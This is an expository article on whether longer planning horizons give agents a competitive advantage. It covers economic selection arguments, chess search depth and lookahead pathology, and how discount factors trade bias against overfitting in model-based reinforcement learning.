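# Does a Longer Planning Horizon Give Agents a Competitive Advantage?

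## What a planning horizon is and why a longer one might win

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it takes consequences into account when choosing what to do. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of some payoff, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Planning horizons matter in economics, biology, the study of games and arguments about artificial intelligence. Many of those arguments about AI rest on the assumption that agents planning for the distant future will outcompete agents acting for the near term. The economist Robin Hanson has defended a general version of that assumption, while the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have disputed it for AI. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because people use "long horizon" to mean at least four different things.

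### Four senses of "long"

Patience is how much weight an agent gives to later payoffs compared with earlier ones. Someone who would rather have $105 next year than $100 today is more patient than someone who takes the $100. Lookahead depth is the number of future moves an agent works through before it acts, as when a chess player checks a capture, the likely recapture and the move after that. Goal horizon is how far in the future an agent's intended outcomes lie. A forester who plants oaks for timber has a goal horizon of about a century.

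*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's task horizon as the length of task it will complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task. To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to task length. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can run unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

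An agent's planning horizon can be long in one sense and short in another. A chess program may have a large lookahead depth, such as twenty moves, but its goal horizon ends with the game, so it will not lose today to make an opponent overconfident in tomorrow's match. A grandmother who pays into an index fund every month for a newborn grandchild is patient and has a goal decades away, but she does not work through a sequence of future moves. An agent can also be patient but have a short goal horizon. The manager of a fund that closes in December may care as much about profits in November as in January of that year, but not at all about profits the year after.

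Patience and goal horizon describe what an agent wants, while lookahead depth and task horizon describe what it does or can do. People easily mix up the two kinds, as in the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After some confusion about "short-term preferences", the commenter riceissa listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean, including how much weight the present gets against the future and how far a search for good actions extends. Christiano replied that the extent of the search depends on how good an AI is at optimising, not on what it optimises for.

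None of the four is memory of the past. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated memory from foresight in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They defined a task's memory length as how far back the agent has to remember, and its credit assignment length as how many steps it takes for the best action to earn strictly more than any other. In their Passive T-Maze, the agent sees a clue at the start of a corridor and needs it at the junction at the far end, up to 1,500 steps later, but the best action at each point earns more than the others within one step. In the older Umbrella Length task, the agent needs almost no memory, but its choice of whether to take an umbrella makes a difference only at the end, up to 100 steps later. Giving the agents a Transformer, the type of neural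 network behind today's language models, let them remember across all 1,500 steps but did not improve their long-term credit assignment.

General intelligence is also distinct from planning horizon, though this distinction is harder to draw. More capable agents often plan further ahead, so a contest between a capable far-sighted agent and a less capable myopic one (one that counts only immediate or very near payoffs) wouldn't show much about the effect of horizon. A clean comparison holds knowledge and computing power fixed and varies only the horizon. This is difficult when horizon is measured by lookahead depth or task horizon, because both partly measure skill. METR reports that AI agents often write code in one go that a person would build up through trial and revision. A system can therefore reach a long task horizon through a fairly short chain of decisions.

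### Discount factors and effective horizons

Patience has a standard mathematical form. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a payoff for each period of delay. Economists often write it β, reinforcement-learning researchers γ and game theorists δ. An agent with discount factor γ that expects the payoffs r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the whole stream at

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

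Suppose the agent can have a reward of 10 now or 20 in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7, so the agent takes the 10. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 18, so the agent waits.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it gives a rough count of the future steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99, though an agent with γ = 0.99 still places about 37% of its total weight beyond the hundredth step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps after which no more than a chosen fraction of the weight remains. If that fraction is 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for a factor of 0.9 and 299 for 0.99. This definition also covers agents that do not discount at a constant rate. Some of these ignore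 everything after a fixed date, and others have a horizon that lengthens in proportion to the time already elapsed.

A discount factor (γ) means little unless we know how long each step lasts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) therefore fixes a window of physical time and calculates γ from it. For a window of 100 time units, γ is 0.9 if the agent makes a decision every 10 units, and would be 0.99 if it made one every unit. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, one step lasts 0.133 seconds. Even a γ of 0.9993 therefore gives a horizon of only 180 seconds, or about 1,350 steps, in a game that can last tens of thousands of steps.

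### What counts as an advantage

A longer horizon might bring an agent a higher payoff in absolute terms, a higher payoff than its rivals, or a growing share of total wealth or population. An agent can gain on one of these measures while losing on another. Milton Friedman conjectured that the firms that survive competition are roughly those that maximise profit. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that this fails when firms have market power, because a firm can hurt itself and hurt its competitors more. Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one floods the market so that it earns 8 and the other 5. The spiteful firm now earns less than before but more than its rival. If survival depends on relative position, it may outlast a firm that maximises profit.

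A group can grow richer while its share of total wealth falls. If two groups start with equal wealth and one grows by 2% a year and the other by 3%, then after a century the slower group is seven times richer than when it started but holds only 27% of the total. The usual model for this is the replicator equation, in which a group's share x changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the group's own growth rate and f̄ is the average over the whole population. *Should we expect the future to be good?* applies the equation to people who care about the distant future. The equation implies that a group that starts at 1% of the population and grows 10% faster than the rest reaches 5% after about 17 periods and 50% in under 50 periods. But a group that outgrows its short-term rivals can still lose share if a third group grows faster. In one of the paper's examples, people who care about the long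 run and have broadly benevolent values start at 1% with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The benevolent group climbs to just over 20%, then declines as the fanatics gain share.

### Hanson's case for long views

In *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats history as a contest among organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future. He expects competition to keep selecting for those that can take a longer view. Over a very long run, he argues, some competitors will both care about the distant future and plan for it effectively, and their advantage should become large enough for them to dominate. Hanson welcomes this because he thinks the world's biggest problem is its neglect of the long run.

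*Long Views Are Competitive* argues that the longer an agent's horizon, the more competition limits what it can do, whatever it ultimately wants. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work, food and even water, and betray friends freely, but one who cares about the next decade has to hold a job and keep up relationships, in competition with other people. A nation focused on getting through two years of a pandemic can let debt mount and schooling slip, while one that wants to prosper for a century has to watch how its fertility, savings and institutions compare with those of foreign rivals. A firm with slightly higher costs than its competitors will almost certainly last the year but is much less likely to stay profitable for decades.

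Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). *Should we expect the future to be good?* quotes its central line, "What natural selection selects for is patience", and disputes it. It argues that people who care about the long run hesitate because they are more aware of how badly a bold action could turn out, while someone chasing immediate interests may reshape institutions for generations without intending to.

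Hanson concedes that the record so far looks quite different from the prediction. Almost all the behaviour that competition has produced is short-term. Predators and prey plan over part of a chase. Human foragers planned only a little further ahead, and it took a lot of cultural selection to get farmers to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Organisations today manage modest plans of a few years but fail badly at larger or longer ones. Hanson observes that even machine-learning systems selected for end-of-game results mostly achieve them by reacting to current stimuli.

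Investment returns are further evidence. Hanson notes in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that they have long stayed well above growth rates, so a group with a long view could save and buy future influence cheaply, yet few seem to. Hanson considers three explanations. The first is that genes may still set our impatience. A child carries half of a parent's genes, which amounts to halving a payoff for each generation of delay, or a discount factor of about 0.97 a year if a generation lasts 25 years. The second is that people may reason badly about the distant future. The third, which Hanson leans towards, is that cultures may not yet have found reliable ways to make long-term plans.

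That concession somewhat weakens the prediction. Billions of years of selection have produced very little long-range planning, so either selection for it is weak or planning that far ahead is too hard to be worthwhile. Hanson mostly thinks it is hard. If so, long views will win once somebody learns to plan well over long periods, and competition alone does not determine when or whether that will happen.

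### The imitation argument

Foresight should also help for a simpler reason, which doesn't depend on evolutionary history. A far-sighted agent, one with a longer planning horizon than its rivals, can copy anything a myopic agent would do. It can take the nearest payoff when that is best in the long run and do something else when it isn't, so it should never do worse.

Let V(s) be the total payoff from a strategy s over the far-sighted agent's horizon. The agent picks the strategy s* with the highest V among those available to it. The myopic agent's strategy m is also available, so V(s*) ≥ V(m). This inequality applies only to totals over the whole horizon. An agent that waits ten steps for 20 is behind an agent that took 10 at once until the wait is over. The inequality also compares absolute payoffs, so Schaffer's spiteful firm can still finish ahead of a rival that maximized its own payoff.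 An agent that cares about its share could instead choose the strategy that maximizes share, and the same reasoning would apply.

This argument is hard to fault mathematically, but applying it to real agents requires four assumptions. One is that the far-sighted agent's forecasts are accurate enough. The agent chooses using its estimate of V. If it expects 20 in ten steps' time and the true figure is 5, it gives up the 10 that the myopic agent takes and ends up with less. It could have copied the myopic agent, but because its forecast was wrong, it didn't know that it should.

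Planning also has to be fast enough. With ten options at each step, there are a hundred possible sequences two steps ahead and a million six steps ahead, and an agent that is still working through them after its rival has moved is worse off for looking so far ahead. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* explains that a longer horizon also makes learning more difficult, because more actions could be responsible for any one reward.

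The agent also has to survive long enough to collect the delayed payoff. A 10% chance of elimination at each step reduces a payoff's expected value as much as a discount factor of 0.9 would, so a payoff of 20 in ten steps is worth about 7 even to a perfectly patient agent. If the agent knows the odds, it takes the 10 available now and gains nothing from its patience. It can do worse than a myopic rival if it ignores the odds, or if its sacrifices raise the risk of elimination, for instance by running down its cash or food.

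Finally, others must not react to its foresight. V(m) is the same for both agents only if others treat them alike. Suppose a large retailer threatens a shopkeeper with a ruinous price war next year unless the shop closes a branch now. A shopkeeper who never thinks past this week will ignore the threat, and a retailer who knows this has no reason to make it, but a far-sighted shopkeeper may give in. Even copying every move the myopic shopkeeper makes might not prevent the threat, because the retailer may still believe that the far-sighted one cares about next year.

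Evidence from several fields helps show how far these assumptions hold. Board games and reinforcement learning mainly provide evidence about forecasts and the effort planning takes. Markets and foraging animals mainly show which agents survive long enough to benefit from their plans, and repeated games mainly show how others react. Simulated economies and language models that run competing businesses involve several of the assumptions at once.

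## Looking further ahead in chess and other board games

Board games let researchers test the effect of lookahead depth almost in isolation. Two copies of the same program can play each other thousands of times, with one searching a move deeper. In chess, the deeper-searching copy usually scores higher. In some other games, and in a few chess endgames, searching deeper leads to worse moves.

### How minimax search works

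Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by minimax search, which assumes that each side will make the move that is best for itself. Suppose White can either take a knight or make a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each. The program counts a knight as three pawns and a queen as nine, and scores every position from White's side:

| White's move | Score straight after it | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Minimax value |
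|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the knight | +3 | +4 | −6 | −6 |
| Quiet move | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A program that looks one move ahead takes the knight, but one that looks two moves ahead also considers Black's replies. Black would answer the capture by taking White's queen, so the capture is worth −6. After the quiet move, Black can do no better than keep the game level, so White makes the quiet move. Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply, so this search is two plies deep. A deeper search passes scores up the tree in the same way, taking the minimum wherever the opponent moves and the maximum wherever the program does.

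If a program could search every line to the end of the game, minimax would always find a best move without any estimates. Chess has far too many lines for that, so the program has to stop at some depth and score the positions there with an evaluation function, a quick estimate of who stands better. The score it gives the current position depends on those estimates, so the question is whether working backwards from many rough estimates is better than estimating that position directly.

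### What an extra ply is worth

In chess, looking further ahead does give an advantage, at least as far as anyone has measured carefully. The developers of Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the strongest in the world, played it against itself with one side searching one ply deeper. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives the results in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. A lead of 100 Elo points means the stronger side should score about 64% of the available game points, counting a draw as half a point.

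| Depths compared | Elo gain | Expected score of the deeper side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 170 | 73% |
| 5 against 4 | 109 | 65% |
| 8 against 7 | 191 | 75% |
| 10 against 9 | 162 | 72% |
| 12 against 11 | 89 | 63% |
| 14 against 13 | 76 | 61% |
| 16 against 15 | 54 | 58% |
| 18 against 17 | 52 | 57% |

The gain from each extra ply varies irregularly at shallow depths, peaks at about depth 8, and then shrinks to little more than a quarter of the peak, though even the eighteenth ply helps. Part of the decline comes from draws, which become more common as both sides play better and which limit how far one side can pull ahead. But draws can't explain all of it, because the gain also falls on a normalised rating that adjusts for how much results vary from game to game, from 289 points at depth 9 to 105 at depth 18.

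Both sides in these matches use the same knowledge, but the side that searches deeper does more computation. Stockfish limits the extra computation by skipping most moves. Version 18 reaches a nominal depth of 20 after examining about 780,000 positions, which works out to roughly two moves per position, while a typical chess position offers about thirty. A "depth of 20" therefore means that the program has followed a few promising lines at least that far and dropped many others much earlier.

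In another of the project's experiments, more planning improved play only when it didn't use up limited time. Stockfish normally works out one best line of play, but users can set it to work out the best two. The version working out two lines was 46 Elo points stronger when both sides searched to depth 18 with ample time, but 97 points weaker when both had the same limited time, because the second line used up time that the search needed for the first.

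### Judgement in place of depth

A player who evaluates positions well doesn't need to search as far ahead. Jonathan Schaeffer led the team behind the draughts program Chinook, and Futility Closet's *Looking Ahead* (2022) reprints his account of a game it lost to the champion Marion Tinsley. Chinook was searching 20 moves deep and scored the position as slightly better for itself. Several moves later the score fell to even, and it kept falling until the team resigned. Tinsley wrote in his notes that the game was already won at move 11, one move after Chinook's mistake. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to discover this. Schaeffer attributed Tinsley's feel for the position to experience and an enormous amount of study.

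Depth can also make up for very poor judgement. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluations with random numbers. With a one-ply search, the program played at random, but its play improved quickly as the search got deeper. This happened because having more moves to choose from raises the expected best score. If a player has thirty moves and each gets a random score between 0 and 1, the highest score will average about 0.97. With only three moves, it will average 0.75. A deeper search therefore tends to lead to positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few, which are usually good positions in chess. Levene and Fenner studied this link between random evaluations and freedom of movement in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*.

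Engines have since gained much from better evaluation. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, introduced a small neural network to score positions. In the ratings published by the Computer Chess Index (2026), it was 168 points stronger than version 11 in the fastest games, which is about what two extra plies are worth around depth 12. In the slowest games, it gained only 90 points. This is consistent with better evaluation and deeper search partly substituting for each other, although rating differences also tend to shrink in slower games. Exact endgame knowledge has also become less valuable. A database of perfect play for every position with six or fewer pieces added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15.

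In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind went further and trained a neural network to choose chess moves without searching through possible replies. It learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The researchers described this as grandmaster-level play, but Arjun Panickssery questioned that label in a post listed on GreaterWrong. Stockfish uses search to score moves, so much of the lookahead had been done before the network played. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, still combine a neural network that evaluates positions with deep search.

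### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Chess programmers knew from practice that deeper search helps, but when two researchers tried to prove it mathematically around 1980, they found the opposite. In the model Don Beal published in 1980, every position is either won or lost, and the evaluation function mistakes one for the other with a fixed probability. Backing up the scores by minimax made the errors more frequent. Nau proved in *Pathology on Game Trees*, also from 1980, that on infinitely many game trees, deeper search brings decisions ever closer to random choice, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. As the depth grows, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same score, and the program then has to pick one arbitrarily. Researchers call this worsening of decisions with deeper search lookahead pathology.

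A small example shows where the extra errors come from. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the player to move can force a win in a proportion p of positions. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions the opponent wins, so 1 − p = p², which gives p ≈ 0.618. Any one move therefore leads to a win for the player making it with probability 1 − p ≈ 0.382. Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges each position independently with probability e = 0.1.

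Evaluating the current position directly gives an error of 10%. Searching one ply gives an error that depends on what the two moves lead to, as Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked out:

| What the two moves lead to | Share of positions | What it takes to misjudge the position | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 14.6% | Both evaluations are wrong | e² = 1% | 0.15% |
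| One win, one loss | 47.2% | The win looks lost and the loss looks lost | e(1 − e) = 9% | 4.25% |
| Two losses | 38.2% | At least one loss looks like a win | 1 − (1 − e)² = 19% | 7.26% |

The contributions add up to about 11.7%, so the search has made the estimate worse. Nearly two thirds of the error comes from lost positions, because a single overrated move is enough to make the program miss that a position is lost. Repeating the calculation with separate error rates for won and lost positions gives an error rate of 14.1% after two plies and 16.0% after three.

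Wilson and colleagues point out that any interesting game must contain lost positions of this kind, since otherwise the player to move would always win. But whether these positions do harm depends on how wins and losses are arranged in the tree. If each of the two losing moves leads to a position where the opponent has two winning replies, the error two plies up is only 1 − (1 − e²)², or about 2%.

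*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that deeper search can harm play in a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one part, the other cuts what remains horizontally, and they alternate until a single square is left. If that square is a one, whoever moved last wins. The harm can occur with the natural evaluation function, which counts the favourable squares, even though this count becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

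Nau also devised a variant in which neighbouring positions resemble each other. Each move adds or subtracts a point at random, and the final square counts as a one if the running total is positive. Two positions that share most of their history therefore have similar totals. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, compared the two games over 3,200 simulated boards for each setting. The test was to choose between a winning and a losing move, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct choices in games lasting seven moves, with five options at each:

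| Search depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's game | 59.4 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 53.8 | 100 |
| Variant with similar neighbours | 96.9 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |

In Pearl's game with five options per move, a player who looks five moves ahead does worse than one who looks one move ahead, but a player who looks six moves ahead never errs, because the evaluation is exact at that depth. Looking further ahead helps only when the search reaches nearly to the end of the game. With two options per move, each additional move of lookahead helps in seven-move games.

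### Why chess mostly escapes

One reason deeper search works better in chess than in Pearl's game is that neighbouring positions are similar, since a single chess move usually leaves most of the board unchanged. Another reason, offered by Pearl, is that chess games can end abruptly. Checkmates and other quick finishes give the search some scores that are certainly right, and scattering such endings through the tree in Pearl's model made the pathology disappear.

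In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek argued that neither feature is needed and that the early models had misrepresented evaluation errors. Luštrek replaced wins and losses with numerical scores and gave the evaluation function the same amount of random noise at every depth. Near the root of an undecided game, most positions are close to level, while further down many are clearly won or lost. If the noise is typically about one pawn in size, a position worth a fifth of a pawn will appear to favour the wrong side about 42% of the time, but a position worth three pawns will do so only about once in 700. Deeper search reaches more of the clear positions, so it makes fewer mistakes about who is winning, and this outweighs the errors that minimax adds. Beal's model had ruled out this benefit by giving close and one-sided positions the same chance of being misjudged.

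Luštrek's reply seems right about chess, but the pathology returned in Luštrek's own model when the evaluation function could give only a few different scores. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) ran simulations along with experiments on two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They found situations in all three games where looking ahead made decisions worse.

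They traced the effect mainly to three properties. Having many moves per position makes a loss harder to recognise. With five losing moves and a 10% error rate, the chance of overrating at least one is 41%, compared with 19% for two. Low similarity between neighbouring positions removes the clusters of wins and losses that let errors cancel. An evaluation function with few possible scores produces many ties. Ordinary chess has many moves per position, but its neighbouring positions are similar and its engines use finely graded scores.

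The pathology also occurs in Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which builds its tree unevenly. It repeatedly follows the moves with the best average results so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, then evaluates a new position and updates the averages along the path. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested it on artificial games up to 50 moves deep, varying how likely each alternative to a winning move was to lose. When every alternative lost, more search made the program's decisions worse, whatever the other settings, but the effect almost vanished when half of the alternatives lost.

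This happens because the search averages the results below each move. In an unforgiving game, the proportion of won positions deep in the tree is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one. If the search spreads its effort evenly, the two averages converge and it can no longer distinguish the moves, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved this only for a very large exploration bonus. For a search of 100 positions, the proof needs a setting of about 330, whereas a common choice is 1.4. In their experiments, however, the problem began at much lower settings than 330. They also found that between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled were highly unforgiving, which is a reason for caution about chess. But real chess mixes forgiving and unforgiving stretches, unlike the artificial games, which are equally unforgiving throughout, and the experiments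 did not show the pathology in real games.

### "When Seeing Further Is Not Seeing Better"

The economist John Geanakoplos and Larry Gray, a professor in Minnesota, drew a broader lesson from computer chess in an essay that HET Website's *Major Works of John D. Geanakoplos* dates to 1991. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* retells their argument. As a forecast extends further, small errors due to limited information compound and the number of possibilities grows rapidly. Beyond some point, looking further ahead isn't worth the trouble, even if computation is free. Good players look a short way ahead and rely on rules of thumb, such as preferring moves that keep options open. Kelly calls this "positive myopia".

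The advice about options fits Beal and Smith's random evaluations surprisingly well, but the argument has held up poorly as a general claim about chess. Stockfish kept gaining from extra plies far beyond the depths at which people search systematically. If computation were unlimited, a chess program could search to the end of the game, leaving no errors to compound. The argument is stronger where the forecaster doesn't know exactly how one situation leads to the next, because more computing power cannot remove that kind of error.

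Chess has almost none of the uncertainty that makes planning difficult elsewhere. The rules are exact, so a program knows which position will follow each move it considers, and all its errors come from evaluating the positions where its search stops. A program that has to learn how its environment works can also mispredict each step. Both chess players see the whole board, so neither has to guess at hidden information. The goal of checkmate never changes, and games end soon enough for players to find out whether a plan worked. Chess is a good analogy for a contest between humans and AI systems only if these conditions hold there too.

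Far-sighted chess players also don't face the kind of threat that the shopkeeper did. A price war would have hurt the retailer too, whereas in chess whatever hurts one player helps the other. An opponent who can carry out a damaging threat will therefore do so whether or not the player has noticed it, so seeing it coming can only help the player.

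## Reinforcement learning with an imperfect model

Unlike chess programs, most agents have to learn what their actions lead to. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, records the results and builds a model that predicts the next state and reward for each action. It then plans as if the model were correct. When the agent has little data, planning over a shorter horizon can earn it more reward, even if it is judged by its total reward over the long run.

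### Why little data favours a short horizon

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door gives an immediate reward of 1, and the right door gives no immediate reward. Each door has a 50% chance of leading to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise the agent gets nothing more. The left door is therefore better by 1. But the agent doesn't know the odds and has tried each door only five times. It found the good place twice behind the left door and three times behind the right, so its model has chances of 40% and 60%.

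The good place is worth γ/(1−γ), which is 99 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 4 for 0.8. An agent with γ = 0.99 expects the right door to bring an extra 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 later, so it gives up the left door's reward of 1 and gains nothing in return. An agent with γ = 0.8 expects an extra 0.8 and correctly takes the left door. With five tries per door, bad luck in the data leads the γ = 0.99 agent to choose the wrong door 38% of the time and the γ = 0.8 agent 17% of the time. With 50,000 tries per door, even the γ = 0.99 agent chooses the wrong door less than 0.1% of the time.

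A short horizon can also lead to worse choices. If the true chances were 40% and 60%, the γ = 0.8 agent would take the left door and give up 18.8, as measured at γ = 0.99. So shortening the horizon helps only if differences of this size in the data are mostly noise.

### Jiang and colleagues' bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out this trade-off in general. They separated the discount factor that measures an agent's success, γ_eval, from the one it uses when planning, γ. The agent's planning loss is how far its results fall short of the best possible, measured at γ_eval in the real environment and from the worst starting state. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

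loss ≤ R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

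The term before the plus sign bounds the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. If γ_eval is 0.99 and the agent plans at 0.9, the horizons are 100 and 10 steps, so this loss is at most 90 times the largest reward. It falls to zero when the agent plans at 0.99.

The term after the plus sign is the loss from overfitting, or treating accidents in the data as real features of the environment. It grows with the square of the effective horizon. A mistake about the next state distorts the value of everything that follows, and the agent can make such a mistake at every step. A longer horizon also makes more policies worth considering, which gives the agent more chances to pick one that looks good by luck. At γ = 0, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal, so errors about where actions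 lead can't affect the choice. As γ rises, the number of candidates in an environment with ten states and two actions can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

More data reduces the overfitting loss but not the loss from ignoring the future, so the best horizon grows. Apart from slow changes in the logarithm, it grows with the square root of n, so four times the data supports a horizon twice as long. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated |Π| for random ten-state problems and found that it rises gradually to about 20. With that estimate and δ = 1%, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 3 steps for n = 1,000, 11 steps for n = 10,000 and 33 steps for n = 100,000. Arumugam and colleagues found that planning with the full discount factor of 0.99 gives the lowest bound only above about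 900,000 samples. The bound covers the worst case, so these figures are much too cautious for typical problems.

### What happened in random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities, and average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent collected 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. Even with 50 runs, it had tried each action in each state only about 25 times. It then made a plan at each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They evaluated every plan in the true problem, using a discount factor of 0.99, and repeated this with 1,000 data sets of each size.

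On average, the best discount factor for planning was roughly 0.4 to 0.65. This gave the agent an effective horizon of two or three steps, although its success depended on about a hundred steps. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

The agent could also find a good horizon without knowing the true problem. The researchers split its data into three parts, built a model from two of them, and tested the resulting plans on a model built from the third. At every data size, choosing γ this way did nearly as well as the best fixed value for that size, whereas no single fixed value did well at all sizes.

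A similar pattern appeared when the agent had an exact simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward. The best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Here the errors came from sampling too few possible futures, much as in the lookahead pathology that affects some game programs.

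These random problems probably favor short horizons. Each action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, so after a few steps its first choice hardly affects where it is. In a problem where one early choice permanently rules out the best outcomes, an agent that plans only two steps ahead could do much worse than one that plans further.

### Discounting as regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation is any restraint that stops a learner from fitting noise. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) treated a lower discount factor as a form of it. The idea also applies to agents that learn directly from rewards without building a model. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained a simulated one-legged robot at discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and measured its total undiscounted reward. The robot did best at a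 discount factor of about 0.99. At lower values it neglected later rewards, and at higher values learning became unstable.

How much performance an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the problem. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studied this loss for accurate models, where a shorter horizon can't help by preventing overfitting. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) built on that work with a bound that depends partly on how much the agent's actions change the odds of reaching different states. If actions don't change those odds at all, as when a website's recommendation has no effect on who visits next, a completely myopic agent loses nothing.

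Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent can't observe its full situation. A likely reason is that an agent that can't tell a good state from a bad one has to act on their average value. These averages differ less than the values of individual states, so the agent has less to gain by steering towards better states.

The best horizon also depends on how far apart the rewards are. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained model-free agents on three grid-world tasks and found that longer horizons did better as rewards became rarer or more spread out. Agents collecting 40 scattered rewards did best with effective horizons of 16 or 32 steps, while those that had to reach a large prize before it expired did best with 128.

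One of their examples shows that a somewhat longer horizon can be worse than a very short one, even when the agent knows exactly what will happen. One path pays 10 at once, while the other pays 0, then 50, then −50. The first path has the higher total, and both very impatient and very patient agents take it. But an agent with a discount factor between about 0.28 and 0.72 takes the second path, because it discounts the loss more than the gain, by enough to make that path seem worth more than 10.

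### Longer plans in learned world models

Researchers now often use neural networks called world models to predict how an environment will respond to actions. A world model usually predicts several steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how small errors then build up, even if each step is fairly accurate.

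*HaM-World* (2026) reports a direct test on four simulated control tasks. The planner tried out sequences of actions in the model, carried out the first action of the best plan, and then planned again. The researchers trained the system with six-step plans, then changed the length of the plans without any further training:

| Task | Return with 6 steps | Best return (steps) | Return with 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
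|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% |

Planning 20 steps ahead also took three to five times as long. On Finger Spin, where returns collapsed, the model's prediction error was 16 times as large after 20 steps as after three. But compounding error may not explain the whole decline. Training with six-step plans may have favoured horizons close to six, and a planner that tries a fixed number of sequences is less likely to find a good one when the sequences are long.

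*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found the opposite for distant goals. It tested whether a planner would rank an expert's actions above 100 random sequences when the goal was 20 steps away. When the planner simulated only five steps, it ranked the expert's actions at the 33rd or 37th percentile on average, depending on the model, where 0 is best. When it simulated all 20, it ranked them first every time. In a drawer-closing task, the five-step planner ranked the expert's actions worse than chance. Simulating five steps of a 20-step task helps only if the planner can tell whether the position it reaches is promising.

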